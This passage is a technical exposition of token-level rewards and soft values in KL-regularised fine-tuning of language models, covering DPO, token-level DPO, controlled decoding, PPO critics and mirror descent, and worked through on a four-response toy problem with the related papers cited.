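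Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, has established how far a policy determines its reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for any entropy-regularised policy one can choose the value function arbitrarily and still find a reward that makes the policy optimal. This is plausible because, with k tokens in the vocabulary, each prefix has k rewards but only k − 1 free probabilities, which leaves one number per prefix undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) finds the same ambiguity and a second one, which comes from moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action. The second does not arise for text, because appending a token has only one outcome. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement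 Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward compatible with a policy, then selects one by a least-squares rule.

Defining "the" reward of a token requires a rule for choosing among the rewards that give the same optimal policy. Allowing a reward only at the end gives the terminal reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Requiring every prefix to have a soft value of 0 gives the log-ratio. The soft advantage needs no such rule, because π*, π_ref and β determine it. Ambiguity arises only when someone treats the soft advantage as the token's true reward.

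### Deriving DPO from token rewards

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the identity to train a policy on people's choices between responses, without a separate reward model. The 2023 paper that introduced DPO treated each response as a single action. Rafailov and colleagues later derived the same method from token-level rewards.

Their argument starts with an assumption about how people choose. Let y^w be the preferred response and y^l the rejected one, both complete responses to the same prompt. Under the token-level Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this choice is

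P(y^w preferred to y^l) = σ(Σ_t r(s_t^w, y_t^w) − Σ_t r(s_t^l, y_t^l))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). People are thus more likely to prefer the response whose tokens have the higher total reward, and the size of the difference determines how consistently they do so.

The rewards are unknown, so the next step expresses them through the optimal policy. Inverting the Bellman equation gives r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s'). Like Blondel and colleagues after them, Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q*. (They use the entropy form of Q, so their equations have an additional β log π_ref.) Since Q* is V*(s) plus β times the log-ratio, each reward becomes

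r(s, a) = β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) + V*(s) − V*(s')

Summing along a response leaves V*(x) plus β times the summed log-ratios. Both responses start from the same prompt, so V*(x) cancels when we subtract one total from the other. This removes the quantity that nobody can compute. The last step puts the model being trained, π_θ, in place of π* and maximises the probability of the recorded choices, which means minimising

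L(θ) = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y^w|x) / π_ref(y^w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y^l|x) / π_ref(y^l|x)))]

In the toy problem, AC and AD have rewards of 2 and 0, so people prefer AC with probability σ(2) = 0.881. Training starts with π_θ = π_ref, so all log-ratios are 0 and the predicted probability is 0.5. At the optimum, the log-ratios sum to 0.760 for AC and −1.240 for AD, a difference of exactly 2.

The derivation gives the same loss as in 2023, but it also shows that each term is a soft advantage if training reaches the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that log-ratios can represent any token-level reward, up to shaping. This is equivalent to the weaker-sounding claim that log-ratios can represent any scoring of whole responses, because choices between complete responses depend only on total rewards, and all ways of dividing a total among tokens are shapings of each other.

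If the exact preference probability were known for every pair of responses, the loss would have a unique solution that fixed every token's log-ratio. But real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. In a comparison of AC with AD, the terms for A cancel, so the pair gives information about C and D but not about A and B. In a comparison of AC with BC, the correct difference of 1 consists of 0.434 from the first token and 0.566 from the second, but any other split with the same sum gives the same loss. The split then depends on how the network generalises from other pairs, so experiments are needed to find out whether trained models' log-ratios locate errors.

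### Is a language model secretly a Q-function?

*From r to Q* is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function" because a language model turns its logits into probabilities with a softmax, and the optimal policy in the entropy form is a softmax of Q/β. One can therefore treat any model's logits as the optimal Q for some reward.

This is correct, but it holds for every model that gives each token a positive probability. Suppose a network has random weights, the reference is any model with positive probabilities, and each token's reward is β times the log-ratio of the two. The random network is then the optimal policy for that reward. So the identity alone cannot show that a model's implicit reward is one anybody intended. Rafailov and colleagues accept this, noting that the training data determines how close the learned advantage comes to the true one.

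Logits also contain a free constant at every prefix. Adding 7 to all the logits at one prefix changes no probabilities, but it raises both Q and V there by 7. The implied reward for the token leading into the prefix falls by 7, and the implied reward for every token that can follow rises by 7. This is potential-based shaping again, and a loss computed from probabilities can't determine the constant. Blondel and colleagues prove an exact correspondence between rewards and logits, which is compatible with this because many sets of logits define the same policy. A tuned model and its reference determine Q* − V* but not Q* itself, so it would be more accurate to call a language model an advantage function than a Q-function.

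Even when the training data reflects the intended reward, a language model may not learn it well. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares the reward that a language model defines implicitly with an explicit reward model, which adds a linear layer to the network's internal representations. The two methods agree at the exact optimum, but the implicit one tends to generalise worse, especially to data unlike its training set, even when both use the same training data, loss and underlying language model. The paper attributes this to the implicit model's heavier reliance on superficial token-level cues.

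### Reading a reward from a pretrained model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, go further and look for a useful reward in a model that has had no preference training at all. They take the model's logits as Q in the entropy form and invert the Bellman equation to get a reward for each token. If β is the weight of the entropy bonus, the rewards along a response add up to

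β log π(y|x) + V(x)

For a given prompt, this ranks responses by how likely the model is to write them. The formula has no reference model, which is equivalent to using one that gives every token the same probability. If the model itself were the reference, all the log-ratios would be 0. The reward one finds in a model therefore depends on the reference as well as the model.

To connect likelihood with quality, Li and colleagues assume that the training text comes from an expert who maximises the true reward plus an entropy bonus. Suppose responses have H tokens and the model's log-probabilities are within ε of the expert's for every token at every prefix. They prove that the preference probabilities computed from the extracted reward are then within βHε/2 of those computed from the true reward. They compare preferences because, as they acknowledge, even perfect knowledge of the expert would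 not identify the true reward.

The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption about the expert, which is reasonable for carefully selected demonstrations. For text collected from the web, the "expert" would be everyone who wrote it, and a common mistake would have a higher reward than a rare correct answer. The paper lists the reinforcement of a model's existing biases as a limitation.

A further theorem bounds how far a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the extracted reward falls short of the expert. This bound grows in proportion to the response length, while the bound for the original model grows with its square. Li and colleagues present this as a proof that reinforcement learning is effective for language models. But both results are upper bounds, so they do not establish that the trained policy is better in any particular case. The theorem also assumes that training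 maximises the reward with no entropy bonus or KL penalty. Since the total reward is β log π(y|x) plus a constant, the resulting policy always writes the original model's most likely response. If we restore the entropy bonus, the optimal policy is the original model and training has no effect.

Their experiments, which they call initial, are more encouraging than this suggests. Using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their method picked the better of two responses on the RM-Bench test with an average accuracy of 70.2%, against 70.1% for the best of four trained reward models. The advantage came from chat, where the method scored 84.7% and the trained models at most 71.2%. It trailed the best trained model in each subject by 5.4 percentage points in mathematics and 6.2 in code. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been tuned to follow instructions, so the comparison does not isolate what pretraining provides.

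The extracted reward also changed with the prompt. On preference data from academic work, its accuracy was 76.9% with a system prompt written for that field and 30.4% with one written for entertainment. In a separate experiment, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own extracted reward with a small KL penalty raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. Concentrating probability on the model's most likely answers could produce such a gain without any new information about which answers are correct.

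### Token-level DPO has a different target

Despite its name, the method called Token-level DPO (TDPO) is not the token-level derivation of DPO. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that during DPO training the KL between the reference and the policy grew faster along rejected responses than along preferred ones. To control it at each token, they begin with a separate objective for each prefix:

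E_{a∼π}[A_ref(s, a)] − β KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s))

A_ref is the ordinary advantage under the reference policy, so it is calculated as if the reference writes all later tokens. The solution multiplies each token's reference probability by exp(A_ref/β) and renormalises. In the toy problem, A and B both have an ordinary advantage of 0, so this policy chooses A with probability 0.5, while the optimal policy for the whole response chooses it with probability 0.607. Zeng and colleagues prove a condition under which a new policy's average reward is at least as high as the reference's. Their solution meets this condition, but the proof does not show that it is optimal for the whole response.

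From there the derivation resembles the one for DPO. The total reward of a response is the reference's average reward for the prompt plus the sum of the response's ordinary advantages, and the average reward cancels between two responses to the same prompt. Solving for the advantage in terms of the new policy π gives

A_ref(s, a) = β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) + β KL(π_ref(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))

The KL term here comes from normalising the reweighted probabilities, and its arguments are in the opposite order from those of the penalty in the objective. By Zhang's formula from the previous section, the normalising term is the average score plus β times this KL. Ordinary advantages average to 0 under the reference, so only β times the KL remains. For soft advantages the normalising term is 0, so DPO has no extra term. After A in the toy problem, C has a log-ratio of 0.566 and the KL is 0.434, which add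 up to its ordinary advantage of 1.

A response's sequential KL is the sum of the KL terms at all its prefixes. The first version of TDPO takes the difference of log-ratios in the DPO loss and subtracts β times the difference in sequential KL (rejected response minus preferred response). With perfect preference data, this loss would recover the policy built from ordinary advantages, while DPO would recover the tilted distribution.

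Zeng and colleagues found that the gradient of this loss tends to increase the KL along preferred responses. Their second version blocks the gradient through that term and multiplies the KL difference by a constant α, mostly set to 0.5. With these practical adjustments, the loss no longer follows from the preference model.

They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue dataset and measured its accuracy against people's preferences and the entropy of its sampled responses, an indicator of diversity.

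| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.20 |
| TDPO, first version | 60.1% | 4.73 |
| TDPO, second version | 67.3% | 4.92 |

The loss that follows from the derivation accounts for most of the gain in diversity but hardly any of the gain in accuracy, which appeared only with the adjustments. The second version also did better than the other methods when GPT-4 compared the quality of responses. But all these results come from 2024 and from models with at most 2.8 billion parameters. On a smaller task with film reviews, setting α to 1 or more controlled the KL more tightly but could make the reward harder to optimise.

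### Why preferred responses can become less likely

One would expect DPO to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. In practice, both often become less likely while the gap between them grows. Rafailov and colleagues explain this by averaging the log-ratio over tokens that the reference itself would choose:

E_{a∼π_ref}[log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))] = −KL(π_ref(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))

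This is the definition of KL with the sign reversed, and it holds for whole responses as well as for tokens. The right side is negative whenever the two policies differ, so the average log-ratio drops below 0 as soon as training changes the policy, although it need not fall steadily after that. In the toy problem, the optimal policy's log-ratios for the four responses are 0.760, −1.240, −0.240 and −0.240. The reference gives these responses equal probabilities, so even the optimal policy has an average log-ratio of −0.240.

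So far this concerns responses drawn from the reference. Extending it to preferred responses requires another premise, which Rafailov and colleagues take from common practice. Developers often fine-tune the model on the preferred responses alone before running DPO, and use the result as the reference. If that reference exactly reproduces the distribution of preferred responses, the average log-ratio of those responses must be negative too.

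When the match is inexact, a more general formula applies. For responses from any distribution p,

E_{y∼p}[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] = KL(p ‖ π_ref) − KL(p ‖ π)

The average log-likelihood of preferred responses falls exactly when the tuned policy is further from their distribution, in this KL, than the reference was. Individual preferred responses can become more likely even when the average falls. The average can also rise if fine-tuning left a gap between the reference and the preferred responses, since DPO may close part of it.

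The fall can happen without fine-tuning on preferred responses. Suppose pairs are sampled from the reference in the toy problem and people choose between them according to the Bradley–Terry model. AC then makes up 35.5% of the preferred responses, AD 14.5%, and BC and BD 25% each. The reference differs from this distribution, but at the optimum for β = 1 the average log-ratio is −0.03 for preferred responses and −0.45 for rejected ones. The optimal policy gives AC a probability of 53%, well above its share of the preferred responses, and the extra probability comes from responses that people also sometimes preferred. With β = 2, the policy moves less and the average for preferred responses is +0.04.

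Rafailov and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning before DPO, using Pythia-2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts. With fine-tuning, the average log-ratios of preferred and rejected responses both fell while the gap between them widened. Without it, the averages showed little trend, and the average for preferred responses stayed above 0. This fits the explanation, though the formula does not predict how large the fall will be in a real model or whether it is harmless. If both responses in most pairs lose probability, that probability has to go to responses that nobody compared, and Rafailov and colleagues warn that this could cause over-fitting.

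## Soft value and average reward under the base model

Token-level DPO has a different target from DPO because it scores a token by the average reward that follows when the reference model finishes the response. Other methods for training and steering language models use the same average, and the notation often hides it. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, write V* for the average, while Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use nearly the same symbol for the soft value. In the notation used here, the average is the base-policy value, V_ref:

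V_ref(s) = E_ref[R(x, y) | s]

V*(s) = β log E_ref[exp(R(x, y)/β) | s]

Both formulas average over the reference's completions from s, but only the soft value depends on β.

Either one can guide generation. At each prefix, multiply the reference probability of every next token by exp(value/β), where the value is that of the prefix the token leads to (or the reward, if the token ends the response). Then renormalise, sample a token, and repeat. This is a local tilt. With V* it produces the tilted distribution, as shown earlier. With V_ref it produces

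π_loc(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(A_ref(s, a)/β) / Z_s

Z_s = E_{a∼π_ref}[exp(A_ref(s, a)/β)]

A_ref is the ordinary advantage under the reference. Using the advantage instead of the value changes the normaliser Z_s but not the policy.

In the toy problem, this policy leaves the first token at 50/50, as token-level DPO does, while the soft optimum gives A a probability of 0.607. The two policies are identical after the first token because only the final reward remains.

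| Response | Reward | Tilt by average reward | Tilt by soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 2 | 0.440 | 0.534 |
| AD | 0 | 0.060 | 0.072 |
| BC | 1 | 0.250 | 0.197 |
| BD | 1 | 0.250 | 0.197 |

The policy tilted by average reward has an expected reward of 1.381 and a KL penalty of 0.164, so its objective value is 1.217. The optimal policy's objective value is 1.240. The gap of 0.023 is β times the KL divergence from the average-reward policy to the optimal policy, and all of it comes from the first token.

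### When the two policies agree

To compare the policies in general, multiply the probabilities of π_loc along a response. The advantages add up to the reward minus the value at the start, which gives

π_loc(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((R(x, y) − V_ref(x))/β) / (Z_{s_1} · … · Z_{s_T})

The product in the denominator is the path normaliser. The tilted distribution has the same factor π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β), but its denominator is a single constant for each prompt. So, as Zhang points out, the two policies agree only when the path normaliser is the same for every response that the reference can generate for that prompt.

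The toy problem fails this test. At the prompt, both advantages are 0 and the normaliser is 1. After A, the advantages are +1 and −1, so the normaliser is (e¹ + e⁻¹)/2 = 1.543, with a logarithm of 0.434. After B, the normaliser is 1. The log path normaliser is therefore 0.434 for responses through A and 0 for responses through B. The odds of A are 1.543 to 1 in the optimal policy, and dividing them by 1.543 gives the even odds of the local tilt.

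The local tilt is also exactly optimal for a different reward, R minus β times the log path normaliser. For AC, AD, BC and BD, this reward is 1.566, −0.434, 1 and 1. Each log Z_s is the KL term from token-level DPO, which measures how far the local tilt moves the next-token probabilities at that prefix. A response therefore loses the most reward if it passes through prefixes where those probabilities change a lot, which are the prefixes where a good choice makes the most difference.

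Some problems pass the test. Suppose A and C are each worth 1 and the other tokens are worth nothing, so the rewards are 2 for AC, 1 for AD and BC, and 0 for BD. The second choice then offers the same possible gain after A as after B, so tilting by average reward gives the tilted distribution exactly. The same is true for longer responses of fixed length if the reference chooses each token independently of the earlier ones and the reward is a sum of separate contributions from each token. Ordinary text is rarely like this, because the opening affects how much is left to decide, which is little after the start of a refusal and nearly everything after the start of a proof.

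### What the average leaves out

The large-β approximation given earlier, average reward plus a variance term, shows what the difference between the two values consists of. It comes from expanding the exponential:

E_ref[exp(R/β) | s] = 1 + E_ref[R | s]/β + E_ref[R² | s]/(2β²) + …

Taking the logarithm subtracts half the square of the second term, which turns the average of R² into a variance. Multiplying by β then gives

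V*(s) = V_ref(s) + Var_ref(R | s)/(2β) + smaller terms

The smaller terms shrink at least as fast as 1/β². The variance term is the leading part of what one might call option value, the gain from choosing later tokens well when the completions of a prefix differ in reward. The base-policy value leaves out this gain because it is the average reward when the reference makes all the later choices.

After A, the rewards have a variance of 1, so at β = 1 the approximation is 1.5, compared with a true soft value of 1.434. At β = 0.1, the approximation is 6, which is impossible because the soft value can't exceed the best reward, 2. The approximation is reliable only when the spread of rewards is small compared with β.

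The cost of using the average depends on β in the same way.

| β | Objective, tilt by average reward | Objective, optimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02496 | 1.02499 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 1.217 | 1.240 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 1.465 | 1.861 | 0.396 |

When β is large, both policies stay close to the reference, so the choice of value hardly matters. When β is small, the soft optimum almost always generates AC and gets an average reward of nearly 2, while the local tilt still samples B half the time and gets an average of 1.5, however small β becomes.

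The average can also rank tokens in the wrong order. If the rewards of BC and BD rise from 1 to 1.1 and β stays at 0.1, B has the higher base-policy value and the local tilt chooses it 73% of the time, although AC is still the best response by far. The tilted policy's average reward falls from 1.5 to 1.34, even though no response has a lower reward than before. Zhou and colleagues also report simple decision processes in which guidance by the average provably fails to maximise the reward, to stay close to the reference, or both.

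### Rewards of 0 and 1

This reversal can't happen if every response has a reward of 0 or 1. The base-policy value is then the success rate p, which determines the whole distribution of rewards. The formula given earlier therefore gives the soft value V* exactly from p and β. V* always increases with p, so both values rank tokens in the same order.

But the transformation affects how strongly a policy prefers the better token. The table shows each policy's preference at β = 0.1 between two tokens that the reference gives equal probability, for different success rates after each token.

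| Success rates | Preference using p directly | Preference using V* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.01 | 134 to 1 | 49.8 to 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 54.6 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |

The optimal policy here depends mainly on the ratio of the success rates, while the untransformed tilt depends on their difference. The untransformed tilt is too weak on hard problems, where doubling a tiny chance of success is valuable. On easy problems, it incurs a large KL penalty by avoiding prefixes from which the policy could still recover.

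Zhou and colleagues use this shortcut, training a network to output a single success probability. The same network works for any β because β appears only in the transformation. For rewards with more than two levels, the average alone isn't enough, so their network predicts the distribution of rewards under the reference policy. Zhang gives the corresponding formula for any two reward levels and warns that the success rate must be for the same prompt and reference policy. A running average over a changing policy generally estimates a different quantity.

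An experiment by Zhou and colleagues illustrates the shared ranking. In a puzzle devised by Bachmann and Nagarajan, several paths lead out from a central node, and the model must write the one that reaches a given goal. Pretrained models tend to pick the first node at random and then follow that path to its end. Guidance by soft value corrected this almost completely, as did Controlled Decoding, which uses average reward. This is expected, because the choice of first node largely determines whether the path reaches the goal, and both values identify the correct one.

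### Which value each method uses

Controlled Decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, keeps the base model frozen and trains a separate network to score prefixes. Its objective at each prefix is

λ · E_{a∼π}[V_ref(s') − V_ref(s)] − KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s))

where s' is the prefix after token a and λ plays the part of 1/β. The solution is the local tilt by average reward. The paper's claim to sample from a solution of the reinforcement-learning objective is correct for this tokenwise objective, and a remark in the paper calls the formulation "more restrictive than the sequence-level RL" behind methods such as DPO. There is a mismatch in how the method uses its scores, though. V_ref assumes that the base model will write all the remaining tokens, but the method steers those tokens as well. Mudgal and colleagues also measure the KL of whole responses in their experiments, and they note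 that this favours the methods that optimise it directly.

The two values are easy to confuse. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, write the optimal policy in terms of Q* and V*, but describe the value of a prefix as the expected return over its possible continuations. They train it on the rewards of responses from existing datasets. Ordinary regression on these rewards would learn an average over the datasets' completions, which may not resemble the base model's. Their preferred loss requires only that the values along a response average to its reward, which many different sets of values satisfy. The resulting scores may still be a useful guide, but the formula for the KL-regularised optimum does not justify them.

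A PPO critic estimates a quantity that can change from one value into the other during training. When the token rewards include the KL penalty, applying the whole-response argument from a prefix onwards shows that the critic's target under the current policy π is

V*(s) − β KL(π ‖ π*), with the KL taken over completions from s

This quantity equals V_ref when π is the reference, because there is no future KL penalty, and V* when π is the optimum. After A in the toy problem, it is 1 for the reference, 1.432 for the example tuned policy and 1.434 for the optimum. PPO usually starts from the reference, so its critic should begin near V_ref and approach the soft value V* if training approaches the optimum. Zhou and colleagues consider this moving target a disadvantage, since V* stays fixed throughout training. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) describes VinePPO as replacing the critic with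 averages over rollouts from intermediate prefixes. This changes how PPO estimates values but does not make them soft values.

Policy mirror descent updates a policy in rounds. In each round, the current policy μ writes responses, and the update aims to multiply its next-token probabilities by exp(A^μ/β), where A^μ is the ordinary advantage under μ. The target is again a local tilt, but the reference is now the policy that generated the data. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Policy Optimization*, take this as the starting point for their method, BPO, and Zhang uses the same target in the token-level version of a method called KLPO. BPO avoids estimating an advantage at every prefix by using one equation for the whole response:

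(R(x, y) − V^μ(x))/β = Σ_t [log(π(y_t|s_t)/μ(y_t|s_t)) + KL(μ(·|s_t) ‖ π(·|s_t))]

Song and colleagues prove that only the local tilt satisfies this equation for every response that μ can generate. For AC in the toy problem, with μ as the reference, both sides equal 1 under the local tilt. The tilted distribution gives 1.217 on the right, so it does not solve the equation. It solves a similar equation that replaces the sum of KL terms along each path with the average of that sum over all responses. Zhang notes that the two corrections agree only when the sum is the same for every response, which is the same condition as in the path-normaliser test.

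Repeating the rounds partly compensates for ignoring option value. After one round with β = 1, the policy chooses C after A 88% of the time, so the average reward after A is 1.762. The second round therefore raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.682. This exceeds the original optimum of 0.607 because the KL penalty in the second round is measured from the new policy. With further rounds, the policy approaches one that always writes AC. Mirror descent can eventually reach a high reward, but without a fixed reference it does not converge to the tilted distribution for the original β.

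| Method | Value behind the token scores | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled Decoding | Average reward under the base model | Local tilt of the base model |
| PPO with KL in the token rewards | Reward minus future KL under the current policy | Tilted distribution |
| BPO, token-level KLPO | Average reward under the policy that generated the data | Local tilt of that policy |
| DPO, Q♯, response-level KLPO | Soft value, explicit or implicit | Tilted distribution |

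The table lists the target policy for each exact objective. Practical versions clip, normalise or approximate these objectives, so a trained model may not reach the listed policy.

### The case for the average reward

The average reward is much easier to estimate than the soft value, because the reward of a single rollout from the reference model is an unbiased estimate of V_ref at every prefix of the rollout. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, training on these rewards converges to a stationary point of the loss that uses the true averages.

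Zhang considers the obvious estimate of the soft value, β times the logarithm of the average of exp(R/β) over a few rollouts. It is too low on average, and with one rollout it equals that rollout's reward. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference succeeds 1% of the time, so the soft value is 0.540. Ten rollouts contain no success about 90% of the time, giving an estimate of 0, while exactly one success gives 0.770. The estimate averages 0.074, whereas the fraction of successes in the same rollouts is, on average, equal to the reference's success rate.

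This is a weaker argument against training a network to predict soft values. As Zhou and colleagues point out, predicting the distribution of rewards under the reference model is also supervised learning with a fixed target, and the network can pool information from many prompts. With 0/1 rewards, training a network to predict the soft value or the average reward takes the same data. But rare successes remain a problem, because the soft value depends heavily on how rare they are.

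Tilting by average reward also guarantees an improvement if the values are exact. Substituting the formula for π_loc into the objective gives

J(π_loc) = V_ref(x) + β E_{y∼π_loc}[log Z_{s_1} + … + log Z_{s_T}]

Advantages average to 0 under the reference, so every Z_s is at least 1 by Jensen's inequality. The local tilt therefore scores at least as well as the reference, which scores V_ref(x). In the toy problem, the local tilt scores 1 + 0.5 × 0.434 = 1.217. The average reward rises by at least as much as the objective, because the objective subtracts the KL penalty.

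*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) proves a related result for a simpler rule, which discards every next token whose base-policy value is below a threshold c and renormalises the rest. The proof works backwards from the end of the response. At each step, it assumes that the filtered policy's average reward is at least as high as the base model's from every longer prefix the filtered policy can reach. If the current prefix has a value of at least c, removing the tokens below c cannot lower the average value of the next prefix, so the same holds from the current prefix. The paper does not claim that the filtered policy is optimal for any KL penalty.

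Some practical evidence also supports predicting rewards directly. *Merge and Guide* (2025) compares networks trained by regression on rewards with values taken from the log-ratio of a tuned model and its reference. The reward predictors often gave better trade-offs between objectives. In one case, the tuned model had converged poorly and its log-ratios were noisy. These results support the simpler training procedure, but they can't show that the average is the better target, because the two methods differ in both the target and how it is learned.

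Song and colleagues report a larger experiment, training Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics problems. BPO reached a peak average accuracy of 50.5% on the 2024–2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, 3.1 to 11.0 percentage points above four other methods. BPO's practical loss gives every token in a response the same group-normalised advantage, as GRPO does, and differs from GRPO mainly in how it corrects for the gap between the current policy and the one that generated the data. The gain is evidence for that correction, and the experiment does not compare average reward with soft value as a training target.

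## Conditions on the environment, the reference model and the penalty

The derivation of the soft value assumes that each token has only one possible outcome, that the reference model stays fixed and gives every token some probability, and that a KL penalty covers the whole response. Agents that call tools, samplers that discard unlikely tokens, and training recipes that drop the KL penalty violate these assumptions. Some violations only require correcting the formula, while others leave the soft value measuring almost nothing.

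### Random tool outputs

The derivation uses deterministic transitions in two places. The equation Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V*(s') requires a single next prefix s', and the tilted distribution requires the probability of a response to be the product of the policy's token probabilities. When an agent searches the web or runs a program, the tool's output also becomes part of the text. The probability of the whole text then includes the probabilities of those outputs, and multiplying it by exp(R/β) changes them too, although the policy does not control them.

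Zhang gives a minimal counterexample. An agent has only one action available, after which a fair coin decides whether the reward is 0 or 1. Every policy takes that action, so the KL penalty is zero and the true value is 0.5. The formula for whole responses instead gives

β log((1 + exp(1/β))/2)

which is 0.620 at β = 1 and 0.931 at β = 0.1. The tilted distribution reaches 0.620 by raising the chance of a reward to 73%, which no policy can do.

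The soft Bellman equation still works if the environment's probabilities stay fixed:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + E_{s'}[V*(s')]

The formulas for V* and π* do not change. The recursion takes an ordinary average over what the tool might return and an exponential average only over the policy's choices. In the counterexample, it gives the correct value of 0.5.

An agent overvalues gambles if it averages exp(R/β) over the environment's random outcomes instead of averaging the reward R. Suppose one tool call always earns 0.55, another earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reference model chooses each half the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy chooses the certain reward 62% of the time. Token probabilities taken from the tilted distribution, which reweights the reference model's trajectories by exp(R/β), would choose the gamble 98% of the time. This is because averaging exp(R/β) values the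 gamble as if the agent could influence its outcome.

The log-ratio of the optimal policy still equals the soft advantage, but the log-ratios no longer add up to the reward minus V*(x). The gap is due to chance: it is the difference between V*(s') for the tool output that occurred and the average of V*(s') over possible outputs. In the counterexample, the only action has a log-ratio of 0, while the reward differs from the value by +0.5 or −0.5. A method such as DPO, which equates summed log-ratios with reward, would therefore credit or blame tokens for the tool's random output. The training code would not reveal this, because the tool's probabilities cancel when the code divides the policy's probability of a record by the reference model's.

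The same problem arises in plain text generation if the grader is random. When a judge model gives different scores to the same response, the soft value must use that response's average score, because exponentiating the individual scores would favour responses that are scored inconsistently. Deterministic tools do not cause this problem, provided the prefix records everything that affects their output.

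Ordinary averages are easier to use than soft values when tool outputs are random. Zhang proves that token-level KLPO, which tilts each token by its average reward, still has the correct average gradient in this case. The random outputs add noise to the loss, but that noise does not depend on the policy being trained. For soft values, Zhang only sketches a method that trains a network to predict V* at the next state. This method would need its own convergence analysis.

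### Tokens the reference never generates

The optimal policy multiplies reference probabilities by positive factors, so a token with zero reference probability keeps zero probability however good its consequences are. Any policy that gave it a positive probability would have an infinite KL penalty.

A language model's softmax gives every token a positive probability, but samplers often remove the unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable next tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Both methods then renormalise the remaining probabilities.

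Truncating the reference model's distribution can reverse the best choice. If the reference in the toy problem generates C after A only 1% of the time and β = 0.1, the soft value is 1.539 after A and 1 after B, so the optimal policy favours A by about 220 to 1. Applying top-p sampling with p = 0.95 to the reference removes C. The soft value after A then falls to 0, and the optimal policy favours B by about 22,000 to 1. The decomposition is exact in both cases, but the second policy is optimal only among policies that never generate C after A.

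The reference must also be the same distribution throughout the calculation. In KLPO, the reference is the policy that generated the data, so Zhang requires its recorded probabilities to include the effects of temperature and truncation. If they came from the full softmax, the log-ratios would refer to a distribution that did not generate the text. Applying top-p only when the tuned model generates text causes a different error, because top-p renormalises the next-token distribution separately at each prefix. The responses then no longer follow the tilted distribution, even if the model learned it perfectly.

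A positive probability may still be too small to help. Suppose correct answers have reward 1 and the reference finds one once in a million attempts. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy succeeds 2.2% of the time, and at β = 0.05 it succeeds 99.8% of the time. (Whether training would ever encounter such an answer is a separate problem of data coverage.)

### Discounting and length averages

A discount γ below 1 multiplies future rewards and penalties by γ at each step, so Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV*(s'), and the intermediate soft values no longer cancel along a response:

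Σ_t β log(π*(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t)) = R(x, y) − V*(x) − (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥2} V*(s_t)

The last sum depends on the path. In the toy problem with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, it subtracts 0.143 from responses through A and 0.1 from responses through B, which lowers the optimal probability of A from 0.607 to 0.596. A soft Bellman equation and an optimal policy still exist, but the policy is no longer the tilted distribution. Brown and colleagues present their method for any discount but use only γ = 1 for language models.

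A discount has a much larger effect on long responses. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end of a 1,000-token response is discounted to about 0.00004 at the first token, so the optimal policy barely differs from the reference model in the opening tokens. The λ in PPO's advantage estimates controls how far an estimate relies on observed rewards rather than predicted values. Unlike γ, it does not change the objective.

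Dividing by length causes a different problem. Suppose a training loss fits the average log-ratio per token, instead of the sum, to the reward:

(β/T) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = R(x, y) − c(x)

Here c(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Multiplying both sides by T shows that the policy is optimal for the reward T · (R − c) instead of R. For example, let β = 10 and let three responses each have reference probability 1/3: a correct one of 10 tokens, a correct one of 20 tokens and a wrong one of 10 tokens. The tilted distribution keeps the two correct responses equally likely. The length-averaged equation gives the short one 39% and the long one 46%, because T · (R − c) increases with length for any response with a reward above c.

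Weighting the whole squared error by 1/T is safer. Zhang proves that any positive weight on a response's squared error leaves the exact solution unchanged if the model can represent that solution. If the model cannot fit every response, the weight affects the result, because a 100-token response counts ten times as much as a 1,000-token response with the same error.

### Where a response ends

The end-of-sequence token is an action like any other and has its own log-ratio. If the reference model stops after a correct answer with probability 0.2 and the tuned model does so with probability 0.9, that token contributes a log-ratio of 1.50. Leaving it out would hide what the tuned model has learned about when to stop, and the remaining log-ratios would not sum to the total for the full response.

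Many responses instead end at a length limit. The derivation allows this if the cut-off text counts as a finished response with its own reward, such as 0 for a missing answer. The soft value can account for the limit because the prefix's length determines how many tokens remain, but it then applies only to that limit. Raising the limit after training changes the problem, because a prefix that needs 3,000 more tokens to reach an answer may be worthless under one limit and valuable under a longer one.

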